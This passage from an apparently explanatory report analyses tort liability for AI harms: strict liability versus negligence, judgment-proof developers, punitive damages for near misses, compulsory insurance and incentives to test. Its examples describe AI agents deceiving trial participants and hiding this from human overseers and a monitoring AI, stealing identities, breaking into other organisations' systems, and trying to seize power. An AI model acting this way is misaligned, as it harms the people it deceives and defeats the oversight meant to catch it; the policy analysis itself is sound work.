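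The earlier example of a $200 million accident shows why. The true probability is 2 percent, and a $1 million precaution would halve it. Suppose an optimistic developer acts as if the probability were 0.7 percent. Under strict liability, it expects the precaution to save $0.7 million in damages, so it does not buy it. Under negligence, buying the precaution removes all liability, which the developer expects to save $1.4 million, so it buys it. Negligence also helps if the true probability is 0.2 percent and a pessimistic developer acts as if it were 2 percent. The precaution then costs more than the harm it prevents, so the court does not require it and the developer can skip it without being liable. Under strict liability, the same developer would buy it because it expects to save $2 million in damages.

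In both cases, the court knows the true probability and what the precaution does. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI, because courts are often as unsure as developers. Teitelbaum's result supports negligence where developers are overconfident about a risk that outsiders understand well, such as careless storage of customers' passwords, but gives much less support for it in the case of the monitor that may or may not work.

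Luigi Franzoni reached a different conclusion in *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (2017), finding that strict liability is better than negligence when the injurer is less averse to ambiguity than the victim and can estimate the probability of harm more precisely. In his model, people would pay to avoid ambiguity, so bearing an unknown risk is itself a cost. Strict liability puts that cost on the injurer, while negligence leaves it with the victim whenever the injurer has taken due care.

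Suppose an ambiguous risk has an expected cost of $10 million. The developer would pay $12 million to eliminate it, and the people it endangers would together pay $15 million. If negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions, strict liability is better by $3 million because it places the risk on the developer. AI developers probably meet Franzoni's conditions in most cases, since they know more about their systems than the people at risk do, and a large company can absorb a loss that would ruin a family. The conditions are less likely to hold for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer, because the victims would then bear most of the loss anyway.

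The two models disagree because Teitelbaum looks at how far the injurer's attitude to uncertainty distorts its precautions, while Franzoni also considers who should bear the uncertainty. Negligence limits the distortion by giving the injurer a fixed standard to meet. A developer can be both overconfident and better informed than its victims, so the models can support opposite liability rules for the same company.

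In *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (2017), Surajeet Chakravarty and David Kelsey consider accidents that victims can also help prevent. A rule that protects one side from ambiguity can expose the other to it, and that side may then take too much or too little care. This setting better fits a bank, which chooses its own fraud filters, than the bank's customers, who can do little about an agent that already has their data.

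### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

A court could apply strict liability to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) without new legislation, but it would have to class training or releasing these models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Many courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by weighing together the six factors in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*.

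| Factor | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm | Experts disagree about this more than anything else |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | High if a model can help to attack a power grid, low for most everyday errors |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | True at present, since testers keep finding ways round the safeguards |
| Not a matter of common usage | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them |
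| Inappropriate to the place | Means little for software that people can use from anywhere |
| Value to the community outweighed by the danger | Hard to show for a system with many useful applications |

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applied these factors to a widely used program that selects patients for extra medical care. The program favoured white patients over Black patients, and Henson concluded that it arguably passes the test. She relies heavily on the fact that the creators of AI do not know exactly what their systems do or how they reach their conclusions. The same is true of frontier models, but her result does not apply directly to them because the program she studied has one narrow task. Henson would also have courts drop the factors about common usage and place when they apply the test to AI, which suggests that the existing test fits AI poorly.

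In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that frontier models themselves are ultrahazardous. He wrote after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Developers say that their models are rapidly getting better at hacking, and Porcaro argues that the models' guardrails will inevitably be imperfect. If so, frontier models will pose some danger to digital infrastructure however careful their developers are, just as dynamite remains dangerous even when handled carefully.

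Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. This is a large obstacle for most of the four hundred strangers in the identity theft example, who face the same obstacle under negligence. The woman who received the wrong drug would have a stronger case if the court thought physical injury was a highly significant risk of releasing the agent.

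The *Restatement (Third)* test for abnormally dangerous activities leaves out value to the community, but an activity in common usage cannot qualify, whatever the risk. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, because they take enormous computing resources. He thinks the available evidence may also satisfy the requirement of a highly significant risk, though he admits that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation".

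American courts define common activities broadly. Shavell points out that a single company's activity can count as common if its effects are everywhere in the community, as with a gas company whose pipes run under every street. Courts have also classed firework displays, the operation of a dam and the transport of hazardous substances as common. A developer could argue that its model is as pervasive as the gas supply, even if hardly anyone else could have built it. Ramakrishnan adds that it will become harder to argue that the activity is rare as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that Chinese models with openly available weights would match his company's newest hacking capabilities within eighteen months.

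Shavell thinks it is a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon before strict liability applies. If strict liability is right for the only person in a town who carries on a dangerous activity, it is hard to see why it would be wrong when a hundred neighbours do the same. He traced the rule to the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938, and found no other country that has it. But courts apply existing law, so his criticism is more useful to legislators than to someone suing an AI developer today.

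Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things. Ramakrishnan cites gun cases in which judges held that the danger comes from improper use, not from the sale. The comparison works well when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a criminal runs the model on his own computer. It works less well when an agent running on the developer's servers steals without anyone asking it to, because the developer has not handed the agent over and nobody has misused it.

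A court could limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line sensibly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear whether a model that can find weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code, is too. He thinks a judge would end up comparing risks and benefits in each case, which negligence already requires. He also objects that strict liability makes developers pay for harm without rewarding them for benefits to outsiders. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a court could consider those benefits when assessing the activity's value to the community.

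A claim under the doctrine would therefore probably fail today, and English law offers claimants even less. The nearest equivalent is the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), which covers dangerous things that someone brings onto land and that then escape. The rule does not separately require the activity to be uncommon, but it protects neighbouring land and does not cover personal injury.

A legislature can avoid the classification problem by making a named activity subject to strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable while leaving negligence and product liability claims in place.

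### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Courts disagree about whether strict liability should cover a danger that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that they could not have warned workers about dangers that were unknown at the time. New Jersey's highest court rejected the defence. It reasoned that an industry's knowledge depends partly on how much it spends on safety research, and that companies would spend more if they were also liable for harm from unknown dangers. Weil makes a similar argument about new precautions. The court also wanted to spare juries long disputes about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier.

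The same court soon confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic. A manufacturer could now escape liability for failing to warn if it proved that information about the danger had not been available when it sold the drug.

California's highest court went further in the manufacturers' favour in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The plaintiffs said they were injured because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The court held that makers of prescription drugs are not strictly liable for dangers that were neither known nor scientifically knowable when they sold the drug. It feared companies would otherwise delay useful drugs or charge much more for them. In 1991 it extended the reasoning on warnings to other products. Ramakrishnan quotes a later decision in which the court doubted that manufacturers could insure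 against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product people might use with theirs.

*Beshada* gives developers a stronger reason to do research, but liability cannot lead to better precautions against a danger that no affordable research could have revealed. It can still compensate victims and make developers more hesitant to release systems they do not understand. Whether that hesitation is desirable depends on how much good the systems do, which was the California court's concern.

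Whether a harm caused by AI counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes the danger. Developers know that agents sometimes deceive people and get round restrictions, but they may not know that a particular agent will open bank accounts with stolen identities to collect sign-up bonuses. A court that asks about deception in general will find the danger foreseeable, while one that asks about the exact scheme may not.

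Foreseeability can matter even under strict liability. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) note that defendants in common law countries are liable only if they could have foreseen at least the type of harm that occurred. Victims of an entirely new type of harm could therefore go uncompensated under both negligence and strict liability. They propose a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by AI companies, to compensate victims whose lawsuits would be hopeless.

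The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products includes a development-risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a similar defence. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test covers the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. An AI developer could therefore lose the defence because of a published paper that its engineers had never read.

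A German case from 1995 suggests the defence may be narrow. A bottle of mineral water burst and injured a child, apparently because of a tiny crack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence because the industry knew that such bottles could burst, even if no available test would find every crack. A victim could similarly argue that AI developers know their safeguards sometimes fail, even if they cannot find each weakness in advance. However, the bottle had a manufacturing defect, and a court might be more lenient about a flaw in a model's design.

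The EU's revised directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, although member states may exclude it for particular types of product. It also changes the relevant date, so the manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of sale or while the product remained under its control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and keeps updating it could therefore be liable for a flaw that researchers discover a year after release.

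## Harms too large to pay for, punitive damages and insurance

A victim who wins under any of these rules can collect only what the developer and its insurers can pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than any AI company owns, and if it killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents, and requiring them to carry insurance.

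### Developers that cannot pay

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses parties whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Under strict liability, such a party takes only as much care as it would if the harm equalled its assets.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million, because it could not pay the other $950 billion. A precaution that halved the probability would prevent $1 billion of expected harm and save the developer $50 million. If the precaution cost $60 million, the developer would not buy it.

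Shavell found that negligence can work better here. If a court would require the $60 million precaution, the developer buys it, because doing so removes its whole liability, which is worth $100 million. It would still refuse a precaution costing $150 million. The advantage of negligence also depends on a court being able to identify the precaution the developer should have taken, and courts often can't do that with AI.

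Companies can also run out of money without any catastrophe. Character.AI runs chatbots that imitate fictional characters and companions. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) put the company's 2023 value at $1 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, while families were suing it over children's suicides and self-harm. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, court papers estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

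The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the company's chief executive, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle five of the cases for secret amounts. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported after the bankruptcy filing that those settlements had not been finalized or paid. Character.AI hopes to resolve all the claims against it in the bankruptcy, where people with injury claims generally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The bankruptcy does not automatically end the claims against Google, which can afford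 to pay.

In early December the company announced two sales: its app for $24.7 million in cash and a technology licence to Disney for another $20 million (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The total is less than the lowest estimate of the company's liabilities. A Delaware judge was due to consider the sales on 7 December, but Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reported that state attorneys general had asked for another week. It is not yet known how much the families will receive, or when.

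The two sales would bring in less than a twentieth of what investors thought the company was worth in 2023. A start-up's incentive to be careful depends on what it expects to own when a court orders it to pay, which may be years after it releases a product. If it expects to have failed by then, or to have sold its most valuable parts, the threat of damages gives it little reason to be careful, even when the harm is small.

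### Punitive damages for near misses

The developer worth $50 billion could easily pay for a $10 million accident. Weil would also charge it for the risk of much larger accidents, through punitive damages whenever a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. People who work on AI safety call such an event a warning shot.

In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug then makes the participants seriously ill. The people who deployed the system presumably trusted it, but they could not have been confident that it would fail in such a limited way. A system equally willing to deceive, but with more ambitious goals, might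 have waited until it could do more damage.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A developer certain to face such a suit would save $1 billion by halving the risk, which equals the value to society of halving it.

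The jury would need some basis for the 0.2 percent. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it and the probability that it would have done it if it could. If they saw a 10 percent chance that the system could disable a national power grid, and a 2 percent chance that it would try if able, the probability of that catastrophe would be 0.2 percent. Adding up the probabilities of all the catastrophes on the list gives a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some.

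The jury would also need to value the catastrophe. When someone dies, relatives can sue for their own losses, but in almost every American state nobody can claim for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil tells Filan that on a strictly literal reading of the law, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He doubts that any court would go that far, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

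Only harms too large to insure would count towards the punitive award, since ordinary damages already cover the rest. Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. At $10 million per life, the figure American agencies use, that would pay for a thousand deaths. His article set the threshold for uninsurable harm at $1 trillion, but he would start with a lower one and let developers raise it by showing that they could buy more cover.

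*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) also proposes paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Deterrence depends on what the developer pays, and there is no obvious reason for someone with a $100,000 injury to receive $20.1 million.

### If few near misses reach court

The example starts after a lawsuit has happened, but a developer deciding whether to release a model does not know whether it will face one. Suppose only one such release in ten leads to a suit. If the developer pays $2 billion in that case, it expects to pay $200 million per release, a tenth of the risk it creates. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) sets out the usual correction for missing lawsuits, which would multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion.

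Whether Weil's own formula makes this correction depends on how one reads it. Each plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's loss, and CT is the total harm for which victims can collect compensation.

EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the injuries, so the last fraction increases the share of the money that goes to people whose injuries had the same cause as the potential catastrophe. In the clinical trial, everyone's injury has the same cause, so the fraction is 1.

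The difficulty is that Weil describes CT in two different ways. He first defines it as the *expected* compensable harm, which is $1 million if a $10 million accident has a one in ten chance of happening. He then writes that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done, which is $10 million once the accident has happened.

| | CT is the actual harm | CT is the expected harm |
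|---|---|---|
| CT | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive damages for each plaintiff | $20 million | $200 million |
| Punitive damages for all 100 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| What the developer expects to pay before release | $200 million | $2 billion |

Only a calculation based on expected harm multiplies by ten, as Polinsky and Shavell would. The $20 million in Weil's example fits a calculation based on actual harm. But Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and that requires using expected harm.

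The choice also affects which safety work saves the developer money. Suppose the developer adds a filter that catches most dishonest recruitment messages but doesn't reduce the system's tendency to deceive. The chance of a small accident falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. If CT is the actual harm, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $20 million, so it saves money by preventing the small accidents that would have warned of the remaining danger. If CT is the expected harm, the award for an accident rises to $200 billion and the developer still expects to pay $2 billion.

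That holds only if the developer has $200 billion. A developer worth $50 billion would go bankrupt, so it expects to pay only 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, and the filter saves it $1.5 billion. The judgment-proof problem therefore arises for near misses too. This developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if at least 4 percent of such releases led to a successful suit.

Weil accepts that his proposal fails if developers can be confident that warning shots are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. Filan worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that two kinds of system might be caught first. One pursues only a narrow task, like the clinical trial, and has no reason to avoid detection once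 it has finished. The other tries to seize power and fails.

Some AI systems do fail in public without causing a catastrophe, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, but this is evidence only about current systems. A system that is better at deception would produce fewer near misses for the same level of risk, so the 4 percent condition would be hardest to meet for the systems that Weil most wants to deter.

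### When experts disagree a hundredfold

If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.002 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the punitive damages fall from $2 billion to $20 million, or $200,000 for each participant. Disagreements this large are normal. Weil's illustrations include a one in 500 chance of catastrophe and a one in a million chance of extinction.

This weakens the main argument for liability, which is that it avoids the need to estimate the size of the risk. The $1 trillion catastrophe has not happened, so the jury has no losses to add up and has to make that estimate.

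One of Weil's two replies is that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of the risk's size, and that regulators have to make their estimates earlier than juries do and with less information. This is true, but a rule requiring a cheap precaution can be right whether the estimate is high or low, while a punitive award changes in proportion to the jury's estimate.

His other reply is that a jury knows more after a failure than a regulator knows before it. But his article on the formula says that evaluators should use the accident to choose which catastrophes to analyse, and should not change their probability estimates because it happened. The jury's advantage is probably the evidence that a lawsuit uncovers, such as internal test results and warnings from engineers, which could show that a developer ignored a known danger. That evidence would be less useful for settling a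 dispute between two experts whose estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred after they have read the same documents.

The errors also don't cancel out easily. Suppose half of all juries accept 0.2 percent and half accept 0.002 percent, making the average award $1.01 billion. Developers then expect to pay about half of what they should if 0.2 percent is correct, and about fifty times what they should if 0.002 percent is correct. Even if juries were equally likely to err by a factor of ten in either direction, they would overcharge on average, because awards that are too high would raise the average more than awards that are too low would reduce it.

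The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting the jury's discretion with a fixed formula. He would list the features that make an AI system capable of killing everyone, and raise the damages steeply for each one present. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the features are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of their discretion. He would accept a good formula written into a statute, but told Filan that nobody has one yet.

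Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that awards like these would improve safety much. He argues that the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A defence team that persuaded the jury to accept 0.002 percent would save its client $1.98 billion.

### Malice and the limit on ratios

American courts would not award these damages today, because a developer that tested its system carefully and believed it was safe has not acted maliciously or recklessly.

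The constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple had won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages from their insurance company, and the Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, or 2,000 to 1 with the correction for cases that never reach court. At 9 to 1, the clinical trial participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion.

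The limit is not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had worked. This is fairly close to Weil's reasoning about near misses. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants punitive damages to apply also to developers who made an honest mistake.

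Weil does not expect judges to drop the requirement of malice for punitive damages. Economists have argued for decades that it makes little sense if the purpose of these damages is to deter, and he told Filan that courts had not followed even Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is. A state legislature could drop the requirement, and a statute would warn companies in advance, which might satisfy part of the constitutional concern. However, Weil admits that when American legislatures change liability law, they almost always make it harder to sue.

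### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes compulsory liability cover, which does not depend on near misses. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to have that much cover before releasing it. The developer could buy a policy or raise enough capital from investors to pay the damages itself. Weil prefers this to a licence that a regulator either grants or refuses, because the price of cover would show whether the system's benefits were worth its risks. The developer would also start paying at release rather than after an accident.

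Insurance helps most when the developer is small. If a company with $50 million had to carry $1 billion of cover, its premium would reflect the cost of harms up to twenty times larger than it could pay for itself. A developer worth $50 billion gains much less from the $10 billion policy that Weil describes as about the largest available. Its assets and the policy together would cover only 6 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

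The premium also has to depend on how careful the developer is. Otherwise, insurance can make the developer less careful, because the insurer pays for the accidents.

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insuring a risk, which include random losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium that both sides can accept. Catastrophic AI accidents have no claims record, and the losses they could cause have no obvious upper limit.

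Insurers facing such a risk can model how an accident would happen. Suppose an insurer is pricing a $10 billion policy against an agent breaking into a hospital network. It estimates a 10 percent chance that the agent attempts an intrusion during the year, a 5 percent chance that monitoring fails to stop it, and a 2 percent chance that the intrusion then causes a $10 billion loss. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is $1 million. But if each estimate is half the true probability, the expected loss is $8 million. An insurer that cannot tell which figure is right will charge closer to the higher one, to avoid a winner's curse of its own.

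Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how nuclear insurers model possible accidents and send specialised engineers to inspect plants. He expects AI insurers to do the same, and argues that they would also have reason to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers usually avoid doing either because their competitors would benefit too. But a catastrophe is so large that insurers would have to pool their money to cover it, so they would no longer be competing.

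Weil and colleagues, who include employees of a Japanese insurance company, agree that insurers will need new methods. They point out that many applications may depend on models from a handful of developers, so a flaw in one model could cause losses under many policies at once. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses faces less of this risk, because most of them are unlikely to burn down in the same week.

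*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurance also cannot make up for the gaps in liability law. An insurer has no reason to charge a developer for a harm that the developer would never have to pay for.

### The lesson of nuclear power

American law already has a scheme for accidents too large for one company to pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear power companies owe after an accident and requires them to carry insurance up to the limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of coverage. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, with every operator contributing after an accident at any plant. The government is responsible for the third layer, losses above the limit, although the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims.

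Trout regards the Act as a success and would copy much of it. Developers would be strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same accident. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

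Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits developers' liability. A limit well above what a developer owns, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make it responsible for more than it is now. He suggests that raising the limit far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful, though it might lead them to build less. If the developer worth $50 billion had to insure for $200 billion, and its premium reflected the risk accurately, halving a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe would save it $200 million a year. That is four times what it would save without insurance, but only a fifth of what the precaution is worth to society. It is also unclear who would sell the policy, since the first two layers of nuclear coverage total only about $13.5 billion.

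Weil thinks the Act is a poor model for AI because the public bears the risk of any harm above the limit. He considers that tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make power plants safe. But nobody can write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. In his view, the Act makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

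Trout and Weil compare the liability limit with different alternatives. Trout compares it with present law, under which a bankrupt developer pays only what it has. Weil compares it with a system in which the developer has already paid for the whole risk through punitive damages. A high limit with compulsory insurance gives up very little if courts and legislatures refuse to allow such damages. If they did allow them, a limit that also covered punitive damages would undo most of their benefit.

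For harms that insurers cannot cover, Trout wants the government to act as insurer and charge developers a fee for each large training run. In the nuclear scheme, the government set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on the risk, which he would estimate by regularly surveying experts, including the developers.

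To encourage honest answers, the survey would give a bonus for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predicted that 10 percent of the group would put the risk above one in a thousand, and 30 percent did, those 30 percent would earn the bonus. A developer's own answers would not count in setting that developer's fee.

This scheme doesn't require near misses or punitive damages, but because it taxes risk, somebody has to estimate the risk before release. In the example, the fee would be about $2 billion if the experts settled on 0.2 percent and about $20 million if they settled on 0.002 percent. The survey might get experts to reveal what they really think, but it can't make their estimates accurate, and under deep uncertainty many of them have no useful estimate to give.

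### What insurers sell now

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure to AI. Many existing policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may be covering AI accidents without having charged for them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business that relies on its general liability policy could therefore have no cover if its chatbot injures someone.

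Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for businesses that use AI tools. It pays when a tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot that used to be right 95 percent of the time drops to 85 percent. Insurers can price this without a long record of claims because they can test the tool first. But the policy might not help if the system was dangerous from the start and the assessment missed it.

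The companies that build the most capable models have found it harder to get insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. If damages were $10 million per death, $300 million would cover thirty deaths.

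## Whether liability makes developers find out about risks or avoid finding out

Insurers struggle to price the risks of the most capable models because there is little evidence about them. More evidence would mostly have to come from the developers, who train the models, run the tests and keep the records. When informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is, getting developers to look for this evidence and share it may be the most valuable thing a policy can do. Liability can both encourage developers to look and discourage them from looking.

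### What lawsuits can reveal

A strictly liable developer gains from learning which precautions work, as the example of the monitoring system showed. It also gains from learning how dangerous its system is, because it will have to pay if it releases the system without knowing the danger and someone gets hurt.

Lawsuits can also reveal what a developer already knows. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath before trial, in a stage called discovery. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study of car safety by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start recalls.

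Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over suicides have also looked for evidence of carelessness. Adam Raine's family alleges that the company brought forward the release of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google launch by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. They also allege that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. A suit over a man who killed his mother adds that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the tests short. Plaintiffs make such allegations before discovery begins, so the allegations don't yet show that a court can extract the evidence.

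Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate how the company managed the risk, while one who must prove only causation does not. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs would investigate under strict liability too, because evidence of outrageous conduct leads to punitive damages and, in practice, to larger awards for pain and suffering.

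Companies can learn only a limited amount from verdicts against other companies, because juries typically give a general verdict, a single answer that covers breach and causation together without reasons. If a jury found against a developer that had skipped three tests, the developer's competitors would not learn which of the three they needed to run.

### What settlements hide

Most viable claims never reach a verdict. If Character.AI's settlements with the families go through, no jury will decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and documents from discovery may stay secret.

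The most informative cases may be the most likely to end in secret settlements. Suppose a victim expects to win $5 million at trial, and the trial would make the developer's files public, leading twenty more victims to sue successfully for $5 million each. Ignoring legal costs, the developer would pay up to $105 million to keep the files secret, and the victim would accept anything above $5 million, so both prefer a secret settlement of $20 million to a trial. The developer then pays only $20 million for $105 million of harm, and the other twenty victims get nothing. Developers whose models have the same fault don't learn about it from the case.

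### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In the simulation described earlier, an agent stole identities in thirty of a million runs. Suppose an engineer records this result, and the developer releases the agent after further training that does not solve the problem. When a victim sues, she can use the record to show that the theft was foreseeable and that the developer knew about the danger when it released the agent. The record also helps her prove causation by supporting her claim that this agent was capable of the theft. If the developer seems to have ignored the result, she may get punitive damages too. If nobody had run the simulation, she would need other evidence for all of this.

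This problem is the basis of Ramakrishnan's case against relying on liability. Companies already have reasons not to look for dangers in their own products, since bad results attract bad publicity. The prospect of lawsuits gives them another reason, as it has for makers of toxic substances. In other dangerous industries, regulators counteract these incentives. For example, American agencies can require carmakers and chemical companies to investigate or report hazards. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, so he expects a purely self-interested AI developer to have less reason to test than a carmaker does.

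Outsiders cannot easily do this work instead. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work at the leading labs, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models. Some of the worst possible dangers are poorly understood, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone make biological weapons. He thinks that learning about these dangers may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and that liability can hinder it. In his published article, he therefore calls tort law "in certain respects perverse".

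He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed, and must give officials or independent firms the power to check that they do. He has changed his mind since September 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now writes that these capabilities are emerging.

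A duty to investigate also avoids much of Weil's objection to regulation, because legislators can order developers to find out how dangerous AI is without first agreeing on the answer. They still have to decide how much testing is worth paying for.

Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and from the history of other products. Direct evidence would be hard to find, since a company that decides against a test for fear of lawsuits has little reason to write that down. He accepts that AI companies do not act purely out of self-interest but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

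### Whether strict liability removes the problem

Under strict liability, the record of the thirty thefts no longer helps the victim prove breach, because she does not have to prove it. The developer can also use the result to prevent accidents that it would have to pay for.

Ramakrishnan considers this a partial solution at most. Evidence that the developer knew of the danger would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering, and damage the developer's reputation. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

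If courts awarded punitive damages for near misses, as Weil proposes, a developer's own test results would often be the best evidence of how dangerous its system was. That would give developers another reason to avoid tests that might produce alarming results, unless juries assumed the worst about those that had not tested.

Strict liability also leaves victims to prove causation, which can discourage developers from keeping records. Suppose an agent will cause $10 million of harm. Detailed logs of its actions would let the developer find and fix the faults that cause half of the harm, but victims who sue could use the same logs to trace most of the remaining harm to the agent.

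| | Harm | Share that victims can trace | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logs | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| Detailed logs | $5 million | 90% | $4.5 million |

The logs prevent $5 million of harm but leave the developer $1.5 million worse off, even if they cost nothing to keep, because they make the harm easier to trace. Without that effect, they would save the developer $1.5 million.

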